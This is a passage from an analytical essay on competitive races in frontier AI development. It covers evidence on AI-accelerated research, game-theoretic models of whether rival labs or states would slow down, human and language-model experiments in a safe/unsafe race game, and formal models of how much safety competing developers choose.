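Developers can also go faster by giving more of their research to AI. For a long time the main evidence for this speedup was self-reports from staff. The independent evaluator METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in May and found that the report's staff survey was weak evidence. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people judge their own gains from AI badly.

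In November METR had better evidence, because it had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate.

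Epoch's public scores offer a partial check. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus, in February 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025. It then rose by 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. That increase in pace is not far from METR's doubling, but it depends heavily on Claude Fable 5. If the second period ends twelve days earlier, with Claude Opus 4.8, the rate is only 16. Anthropic was also catching up with OpenAI for much of that time, and the frontier as a whole kept improving at its old pace.

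There are limits to what faster coding can do. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, has written about what Anthropic's growing output of code implies for its research, and the discussion of his post includes a simple limiting case. If coding takes a fraction $f$ of the work and the rest goes no faster, then even free and instant code speeds up the whole by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

With $f=0.5$, the speed can at most double. For a larger speedup, AI would have to take over some of the remaining work, such as choosing what to try.

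Rivalry is probably not the main reason developers use AI this way, since a lone developer would also do it to save money and time. But competition makes it harder to stop. A company that kept AI out of its research for a year to understand the results first would fall behind companies that kept using it.

### When more competition slows progress

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition helps or harms innovation. Aghion, Bloom, Blundell and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, argued that it does both. They measured innovation in British industries between 1973 and 1994 by counting patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation was highest at a moderate level of competition and lower on either side, forming an upside-down U.

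Their explanation starts with an industry of two firms. A firm that is one step ahead earns $\pi_1$, each of two level firms earns $\pi_0$, and a firm that is behind earns nothing. Pulling ahead of a level rival is therefore worth $\pi_1-\pi_0$, while catching up is worth $\pi_0$. Tougher competition lowers prices when the firms are level, which reduces $\pi_0$. Suppose $\pi_1$ is 10 and competition pushes $\pi_0$ down from 5 to 1. The reward for pulling ahead rises from 5 to 9, but the reward for catching up falls from 5 to 1.

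When competition is mild, a little more of it increases innovation, because laggards catch up quickly and firms that are mostly level try harder to get ahead. More competition reduces innovation when it is already fierce, because one firm soon pulls ahead, the other sees little point in following, and the industry spends most of its time in that state.

Anthropic and OpenAI, less than a month apart, look like the level firms, and each has a strong reason to pull ahead of the other. It is less clear whether falling behind discourages the laggards. In April 2025 Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick scored 14 points below OpenAI's o3, a gap equal to about a year's progress. Meta then set up a new laboratory, and a year later its Muse Spark was six points behind the best model. The French company Mistral went from less than three points behind the best model in July 2024 to 19 points behind in April 2026,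 though it was still releasing models. Meta could fund its recovery from its advertising business, so the difference between the two companies may have more to do with money than with discouragement.

The theory also fits AI imperfectly. In its simplest version, the leader can never be more than one step ahead and so has no reason to keep innovating, but AI leaders keep innovating. If they expect AI to speed up their own research, a long lead is worth more to them than a short one.

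Competing developers also repeat each other's work. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, with scores half a point apart. The second model gave customers a choice and pushed prices down, but it hardly advanced the state of the art. Some of this duplication is useful, because any one attempt may fail. If each laboratory has an even chance of finding a particular method within a year, the chance that at least one finds it is 50% with one laboratory, 75% with two and 87.5% with three. Each extra laboratory costs as much as the last but adds half as much to the chance of success. Pooling the chips of all three might get further, provided that the combined laboratory kept trying several approaches.

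## Whether each side would slow down if the other did

Rival laboratories would have to stop competing before they could pool their chips, and so would two governments that wanted more time to make AI safe. Whether they could stop depends on what each would do if it knew the other was holding back. A side that would also hold back needs only reassurance that the other will, while one that would try to pull ahead needs a stronger reason to stop, such as a penalty.

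### Two games

Game theorists call the harder case a prisoner's dilemma and the easier one a stag hunt. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is this side's payoff and the second is its rival's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This side holds back | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| This side races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Stag hunt | Rival holds back | Rival races |
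|---|---|---|
| This side holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| This side races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The tables are the same except that the 2s and 3s are swapped. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the rival does, even if it knows the rival has stopped. Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each. In this game, promises to slow down will fail unless something makes breaking them worse than keeping them.

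The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a hare alone. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both sides hold back and one where both race. Which one happens depends on what each side expects the other to do. If $q$ is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth $3q$ and racing is worth $2q+(1-q)$, so holding back is better when $q$ exceeds one half. In this game, two sides who both want to stop may still race because neither trusts the other enough.

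### The probability at which the game changes

People who say that nobody can afford to stop are usually describing a prisoner's dilemma. But the danger of the technology affects which game it is. Suppose two sides can each build superintelligence. The winner gains $W$ and the loser loses the same amount. With probability $p$, the winner's system escapes control and costs both sides $D$. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. This side can then expect:

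| This side | Rival | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | $0$ |
| Builds | Holds back | $(1-p)W-pD$ |
| Holds back | Builds | $-(1-p)W-pD$ |
| Builds | Builds | $-pD$ |

If the rival builds, building is always better, because it gives this side a chance of winning and adds no danger. If the rival holds back, building is better only when $(1-p)W-pD$ is positive, which means

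$$p<\frac{W}{W+D}.$$

The race is a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and a stag hunt above it. The threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good ($D=W$), 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. So someone who thinks human extinction is vastly worse than victory is good should want to stop even if the probability of extinction is low, provided the rival stops too.

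Amodei and Elon Musk have both publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. If they think it would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good, they are at or above the threshold. That alone would not make a joint halt work. Holding back is the better choice only if the chance $q$ that the rival does the same satisfies

$$q>\frac{(1-p)W}{pD}.$$

With $D=9W$ and $p=11\%$, this side must be 90% sure that its rival has stopped before it will stop too. At $p=20\%$ it needs to be 44% sure, and at $p=50\%$ only 11%. Mutual restraint first becomes stable at the threshold, but just above it a small doubt about the rival is enough to restart the race.

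### Testing the assumptions

The threshold compares building alone with nobody building, so it doesn't depend on the assumption that both sides are equally likely to win a race, or on how bad losing would be. Fear of a Chinese victory therefore cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does make cooperation harder. With $D=9W$ and $p=20\%$, a side needs to be 44% confident that the other will hold back if losing is as bad as winning is good, and 62% confident if losing is three times as bad.

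Unequal chances of winning matter more when the danger is small. With $D=9W$, a side with an 80% chance prefers an open race to joint restraint if $p$ is below about 6%. It would then refuse even a perfectly enforceable agreement.

The assumption that both sides agree on $p$ is less likely to hold. Suppose American leaders put $p$ at 20% and Chinese leaders put it at 5%, again with $D=9W$. China would build regardless of what America did, and America would then build too. One optimist is enough to keep both sides racing, and an optimist is more likely to turn up among half a dozen frontier developers than among two. Each side may also think its own engineers are more careful than the other's, a belief that makes racing more attractive in Tan's model.

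The result also depends heavily on whether only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. Suppose instead that the loser's system is just as likely to escape and just as deadly. A side that joins the race then adds a second chance of disaster. Whenever $p$ exceeds $W/D$, it does better to hold back, even if its rival builds. With $D=9W$, this threshold is 11%, barely above the old one. At higher probabilities, each side would stop without an agreement. Developers who quote such probabilities keep building, so they presumably trust their own systems more than their rivals', or value winning more than this example allows.

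They may well value it more. Victory could mean shaping the whole future to fit one's own values. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may also see it as the difference between dying and living for a very long time. If $W$ equals $D$, the threshold is 50%, and if $W$ is twice $D$, it is 67%. A joint slowdown would only postpone these benefits, though a leader in his seventies might fear dying before they arrive. This objection is hard to answer because $W$ is the leader's own valuation, which outsiders can't observe.

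### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They take two premises from people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational and well informed, and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these premises are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

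They begin with war. A nuclear power that is about to lose its ability to retaliate has a reason to attack the other side's data centres before the project is finished. The United States could avoid this risk in three ways, none of them promising:

- China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win.
- The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given the size of the data centres and the number of people involved.
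- China might think it could still win. That would require a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

A state that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. An AI that can defeat every army is as dangerous to its makers as to anyone else. It would also have to improve very suddenly to give a decisive advantage, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Sudden improvement leaves little time to find new ways of controlling it. If the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same overwhelming power at home, so the United States could win the race and cease to be a democracy.

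Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would hold back if it trusted the other to do so. In their illustration, both states get 10 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will. This fits their claim that inspections wouldn't need to be close to perfect.

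In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, a state needs much more trust to hold back. It is 90% sure that it can control its own superintelligence, sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. It therefore builds, because building carries a 10% chance of ruin and holding back carries a 20% chance. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would do the same. The confidence a state needs in its rival's restraint could thus be anywhere from 11% to 90%, depending on payoffs that they chose for illustration.

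Their weakest premise is that states mainly want to survive, because some who favor racing want more than safety. The American plan of July 2025 aims at "global dominance". A government that values winning for its own sake has a larger $W$, and may be back in a prisoner's dilemma. The claim about a decisive advantage is also doubtful, as Fearon's objections show, but if it is false, much of the reason to race disappears.

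### What Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic discussed the arrival of AGI. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said a "slightly slower pace" might be good for society but would require coordination. Amodei thought AI that could do everything people can might be one or two years away, but said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline of five to ten. When the moderator told him he could just slow down, he replied that foreign adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. If America stopped selling them chips, he said, the competition would be "between me and Demis", and he was very confident they could work it out.

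In another interview there, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he said, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* described the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would prefer to slow down but none would do it alone. That is equally true of a stag hunt, in which each side would keep to a joint pause if the others did. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side might also recommend a pause but would then be tempted to break it. To tell the two apart, Chang would have had to ask what Hassabis would do if everyone else had already stopped and nobody could prevent Google from continuing. Amodei's answer suggests that he sees a prisoner's dilemma with China, against which he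 wants enforcement, and a stag hunt with Hassabis, with whom he expects an understanding to be enough. He didn't mention OpenAI, Meta or xAI, which would have to join that understanding.

In July, Hassabis made a more specific proposal for an American watchdog that could coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports that developers would share new models with the watchdog 30 days before launch. Because the plan would also constrain Google, it is better evidence that he would slow down than an answer given on stage, but it leaves open whether he would stop without a watchdog if his rivals did.

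### A race with safe and unsafe moves

Executives' statements do little to answer this question, so some researchers have studied how players behave in artificial races. Many of these experiments use a game from *To regulate or not*. In each round, a developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs money and moves it one step forward, while UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it, say, one and a half steps. The faster developer earns more in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Playing UNSAFE also risks a setback that wipes out the developer's earnings. This risk rises with the share of rounds in which the developer plays UNSAFE, up to a maximum of $p_r$.

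Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever earns more. Some always play SAFE and some always play UNSAFE. Others start with SAFE and then repeat their rival's last move. When the race is short and the prize is much larger than the income from each round, the result depends on $p_r$ and on the speed $s$ of an UNSAFE player. Players are better off if they all play SAFE when

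$$p_r>1-\frac{1}{s},$$

but SAFE play spreads through the population only when

$$p_r>1-\frac{1}{3s}.$$

For $s=1.5$, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, players come to act recklessly, although they would all do better by being careful. Below 33%, the players as a group gain from taking the risk. In very long races, the income from each round matters more than the prize at the end, and careful players do better.

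Both of the games above, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, appear in this model. Suppose an even share of the prize, averaged over the rounds of a SAFE race, is worth 1. Two SAFE players then get 1 each. A lone UNSAFE player wins the whole prize sooner and can expect $3(1-p_r)$, while its SAFE rival gets nothing. Two UNSAFE players can expect $1.5(1-p_r)$ each. Being the only UNSAFE player is better than both playing SAFE until $p_r$ reaches 67%, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma when $p_r$ is between 33% and 67% and a stag hunt above that. Between 67% and 78%, each player would play SAFE if it were sure its rival would too, but the population still ends up UNSAFE because a SAFE player gets nothing if its rival plays UNSAFE.

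### How people played it

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to play a similar game online. They paired strangers and told each to imagine running a company in a technological race. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know when it would end. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

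Before collecting the data, they registered two main hypotheses: people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and their attitude to risk, measured by an earlier choice between gambles, would affect how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither. The payoffs help explain the first result. The table shows the points a player could expect in a nine-round race, next to the share of Unsafe choices participants made after the first round.

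| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against an always Safe rival | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

A player who is even half a step ahead wins the whole prize, so choosing Unsafe once against a careful rival raises the expected reward from 59 points to about 100, even at the highest risk. Players therefore had good reason to choose Unsafe occasionally at every risk level. A real developer, though, probably can't win a market by skipping one test. People chose Unsafe significantly more often when the risk was 10%, but the researchers added that group only after seeing how people behaved in the other two.

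When the hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that participants copied their rivals. A participant's odds of playing Unsafe roughly doubled if the rival had just played it. This finding bears most directly on whether one side would slow down if the other did, and it suggests that many people would, at least for a round.

Fernández Domingos and Han also report that people took more risks when they were behind, but the evidence is thinner than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. This result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated odds fell slightly with each step behind. The researchers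 warn that these are associations, because every choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

### How language models played it

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Humans had chosen it 56% of the time.

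GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but averages hide how the players behaved. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among the humans but only two among the runs of Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, while humans changed their behaviour far less. The model played much like someone who looked only at the first two columns of points in the table above.

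Describing a company's executive as highly willing to take risks instead of highly cautious raised the models' share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five.

The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. The stronger models may do better, but the test shows a model can give sensible-looking answers without keeping track of who is ahead.

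### From players to companies

Games like these can show that a set of incentives is enough to make ordinary people take risks, even without shareholders or national pride. They can also help researchers decide what to look for in real companies, such as whether one laboratory shortens its testing after a rival does, but they don't measure how often that happens. Everyone in the human experiment had a rival, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition.

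The players' situation also differed from an AI company's in ways that made caution easier in some respects and harder in others. Players knew the exact risk and saw every choice their rival made, so they could easily reward caution. A company sees little of its rivals' safety work and may assume the worst. A setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas much of the damage from a company's risk could fall on other people, which would give the company less reason to be careful. On the other hand, players could not talk to each other, while executives can meet, make public promises and ask governments for rules. Players also had only two levels of care to choose from.

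## How much safety a competing developer chooses in formal models

In three formal models, developers choose how careful to be on a continuous scale, as real developers can. To move faster, a developer cuts precautions in one model, safety spending in another, and time for learning to control its AI in the third.

### Cutting precautions to win

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model $n$ teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest $c-s$ builds its AI first. That AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$, where $s$ is the winning team's safety level.

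A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival's AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call $e$ the teams' enmity. At $e=0$ a team does not mind who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company that would lose a huge market to the winner has high enmity even if it feels no hatred, so $e$ is in effect the size of the prize in this model.

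Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and its safety level ranges from 0 to 1, so $\mu$ measures how much capability can matter relative to safety. If $\mu$ is 0.1, a team gains ten times as much from dropping all precautions as from the largest possible advantage in capability. If $\mu$ is 5, a team with the lowest possible capability cannot catch one with the highest, even by dropping all precautions.

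Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team leads the second by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the second team can overtake it only by dropping to just below $s-\Delta$. Overtaking would then be worth about $s-\Delta$, while letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The second team stays behind as long as

$$s\le\frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting its rival to overtake. It therefore chooses a safety level of $s=\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is the capability gap and $e$ is the teams' enmity, or total safety if the gap is larger than $e$. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to 60%. Two equally capable teams take no precautions unless their enmity is zero.

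Now suppose no team knows any capability, even its own. All teams choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. But it also adds $\varepsilon$ to the danger in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The two effects balance at

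$$s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at total safety if this exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both lower $s$.

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability $x$ and chooses $s=x/(en-e+1)$, again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the greatest risks. The table gives the probability of disaster in all three cases when $\mu=1$, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
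|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the outcome in this model is always safest when teams know nothing about their own or one another's capabilities. A team without this information has to choose one level of precaution for every situation, whereas a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, takes fewer precautions. If teams do know their own capabilities, whether it is safer for them to know one another's as well depends on their enmity and on $\mu$.

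More teams mean more danger, with one exception. If each team knows only its own capability, with $\mu=5$ and $e=0.5$, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team can win only if all its rivals are weak too, which is less likely with four rivals than with one. If everyone's capability is public, the same change raises the risk from 10% to 22%, because with five teams the runner-up is usually closer to the leader.

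In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Today's companies publish test scores and can roughly compare their capabilities. With Anthropic and OpenAI less than a month apart, the model predicts that they would take almost no precautions, but they do take some. Either skipping precautions speeds up development less than the model assumes, or companies are restrained by something the model leaves out, such as the courts and customers that Askell and colleagues described.

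The most important assumption is that safety slows development, at a rate set by $\mu$. Armstrong and colleagues do not estimate $\mu$, yet changing its value can move the result from near-certain disaster to no risk. They think the technology largely determines $\mu$, and that the best anyone can do is steer research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks.

Enmity is easier to change. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner gives away half, and the firms value the donations at 80% of what the same money would be worth to the winner, an enmity of 1 falls to about 0.56. With two teams, $\mu=1$ and public capabilities, this cuts the risk from 67% to 45%. Firms gain most from such a pledge when the competition is most dangerous. The weak point is enforcement,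 because a firm that wins this much may be powerful enough to break the pledge.

### Dividing a fixed budget

In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety delays AGI but lowers the chance of "doom", a catastrophe that hits every firm. If more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

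A simple contest in which a firm's chance of being first equals its share of all spending on speed shows why. A firm with no rivals is certain to be first, so it gains nothing by spending more. If one of two equal firms spends 1% more, its chance rises by about 0.5%. For one of five equal firms, the increase is about 0.8%, because its rivals account for a larger share of the spending. The industry's total budget stays the same, so whatever the firms add to speed comes out of safety.

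Each firm may go on racing even when it would prefer that nobody built AGI. Suppose the prize is worth 10, doom costs each firm 10, and AGI has a 20% chance of ending in doom. With two equal firms, each can expect

$$\frac{0.8\times 10}{2}-0.2\times 10=2.$$

With five firms, each can expect $-0.4$. A firm that drops out can expect $-2$, because it still suffers if one of the others causes doom, so each firm stays in. The critical market size in this example is four firms, where the expected value is zero. It would be smaller if competition also raised the risk, as it does in the full model. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the authors work, quotes Dziuda as saying that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The logic resembles that of Tan's two states, except that here the number of competitors determines whether the race has a negative value.

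When every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the risk of doom falls if the market is smaller than the critical size and rises if it is larger. A likely reason is that firms in a small market expect to gain from AGI and spend partly to bring it forward. Once they have enough resources to reach it soon anyway, further speed is worth less to them and they can put more into safety. Firms in a crowded market expect to lose from AGI, so they have a reason to go slowly and postpone the loss. But when their rivals also have more resources and move faster, one firm's restraint postpones the loss very little, so it has less reason to hold back.

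A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a market with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and speed. In the model, a cautious public AI project can also help, because private firms would respond by becoming more careful. They would respond in the same way to a competitor that credibly committed to caution, and all of them could end up better off.

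The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that new firms bring no resources of their own. Splitting one laboratory's chips among three is quite different from adding two laboratories with their own chips and safety staff, such as xAI and Meta. The model is also static, like that of Armstrong and colleagues. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that static models leave out whether developers can watch each other and stop together.

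### The racing hurdle

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, models a takeoff period that starts when AI can do the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of $N$ laboratories has its own chips and chooses only how fast to go, by setting the share $x$ of its compute that it spends on making AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5% of compute, and the rest serves customers. Because safety knowledge builds up over time, a laboratory makes its AI safer by reaching the end of the takeoff later.

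A catastrophe at any laboratory leaves all of them with nothing. If there is none, each keeps a business worth $B$ and one of them also wins a prize $\Pi$. Every month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a given rival to the prize by $e^{\kappa}$. Gan sets $\kappa$ at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. Laboratory $n$ then maximises

$$U_n=e^{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_m H(x_m)}\;e^{-rT(x_n)}\;(\Pi p_n+B).$$

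The first factor is the probability that no laboratory causes a catastrophe, where $H(x)$ is the danger that accumulates over a takeoff at research share $x$. The second reduces the value of a later arrival, where $T(x_n)$ is the arrival date and $r$ is the monthly discount rate. The last is what the laboratory can expect to own, where $p_n$ is its chance of winning the prize.

Suppose three laboratories are level and one considers arriving a month later. Let $B$ be 1 and $\Pi$ be 3. The laboratory can expect to own $3\times\tfrac13+1=2$, half of which comes from the prize. In general the prize makes up a share $\pi=\Pi/(\Pi+NB)$ of what the laboratories own between them, here 0.5. The delay has two costs:

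- Everything arrives a month later, which costs $r$, or 0.25%.
- The laboratory's chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3% to 31.7%. What it can expect to own falls from 2 to about 1.95, or by 2.5%. In symbols, this cost is $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$.

The benefit is a smaller risk of catastrophe. Let $V$ be the reduction in accumulated danger if every laboratory arrives a month later. One laboratory causes only $1/N$ of the danger, so its own delay saves $V/N$. The delay is worthwhile if $V/N$ exceeds the two costs together. Multiplying through by $N$ gives the racing hurdle:

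$$V>Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

For three laboratories this is $3\times0.25\%+7.5\%\times2\times0.5=8.25\%$. If the probability of catastrophe is 75%, a one-month delay by all three laboratories would just meet this hurdle by lowering the probability to about 73%. Each racing laboratory refuses any delay that would lower it by less.

If a common rule makes all three laboratories wait, nobody's chance of winning changes. The whole of $V$ counts as a benefit and the only loss is $r$, so the laboratories would accept the delay as long as $V$ exceeds 0.25%, a threshold 33 times lower.

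The racing hurdle has three parts:

$$\underbrace{r}_{\text{discounting, }0.25\%}+\underbrace{(N-1)r}_{\text{hazard externality, }0.5\%}+\underbrace{\kappa(N-1)\pi}_{\text{contest for the prize, }7.5\%}.$$

The hazard externality arises because one laboratory's accident ruins all three, but the laboratory that hurried considers only its own loss. A common rule takes into account the harm laboratories do to one another, but not the harm a catastrophe would do to people who don't own an AI company, or what customers would gain from having better AI sooner.

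### Two, three and four laboratories

With two laboratories and the same $\Pi=3B$, the prize's share $\pi$ rises to 0.6 and the hurdle is $0.5\%+4.5\%=5.0\%$. With four, $\pi$ falls to 0.43, but each laboratory has more rivals to take the prize from, so the hurdle rises to $1.0\%+9.6\%=10.6\%$. In Gan's baseline, a month of delay saves more when the laboratories move faster, so they keep speeding up until the saving reaches their hurdle or they run out of compute.

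| | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing laboratories | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 95% is the maximum possible because 5% is fixed for safety. For this table, Gan assumes that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each extra laboratory adds its own danger instead, the hurdle peaks at three laboratories, and a fourth can make each of them slow down slightly. Total risk still rises as the number of laboratories increases from one to five in every case Gan calculated.

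Under the common rule, research almost stops, but the takeoff still finishes because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Compute grows nearly 3,000-fold over 69 months, so 0.06% of the final amount is more than half of the starting amount. A government might not accept such a long delay. If the rule can add at most 12 months, the best share of compute for research is 7.7%, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 47%.

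### How much of the danger comes from the prize

Gan also calculates what would happen if only one cause of haste disappeared, either because the prize went to a random laboratory regardless of speed or because each laboratory had to take into account the full danger of its own research.

| | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
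| No hazard externality, but a prize for speed | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| No prize for speed, but a hazard externality | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The risk is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. Removing the contest for the prize first lowers the risk by 63 points, or 91% of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards then closes only 39% of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

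The order matters because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives every advantage of speed, including a better chance of winning, three times as much weight relative to that danger. Either change alone would remove most of the danger, so it would be wrong to say that the prize causes 91% of it.

### Safety rules, open research and one careful laboratory

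In this model, if every laboratory had to devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%, the racing laboratories would put all the rest into research and leave none for customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also controlled their speed. If safety research yielded 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall to 63% at the old pace, but the laboratories would speed up and raise it to 66%. Safety rules still help, but laboratories offset part of the benefit by going faster. The White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, would leave the racing hurdle unchanged.

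Open research has a much larger effect. If every laboratory immediately publishes its capability discoveries, all of them work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, which ends the contest. Each laboratory's research also brings forward everyone's arrival and adds to the shared danger in the same proportion, so the hazard externality disappears too. The hurdle falls to $r$, as it does under a common rule.

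In practice, a laboratory that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes, and one that keeps some of its work secret has its own incentive to hurry. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who can also read published results. It also doesn't explain why a company would agree to publish. The result is of little use for judging companies that release a model's weights but keep their training methods and next model private.

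One laboratory limiting its research alone reduces the risk much less than a common limit on all three would. If one cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. A looser limit does no better in proportion. If one laboratory limits itself to 5%, the risk falls to 65%, while a common limit of 5% would lower it to 40%.

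When one laboratory slows down a little, its rivals may not follow. They become more likely to win the prize, and their response depends on how large it is compared with their existing business. If the prize is very large, they have less left to gain from speed and slow down too. With a smaller prize, they speed up because each step ahead is worth more to them than before. With three laboratories, the turning point is $\Pi=3B$. Gan assumes exactly this value, so a small slowdown by one laboratory has no effect on its rivals' speed.

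### Where the numbers come from and where they fail

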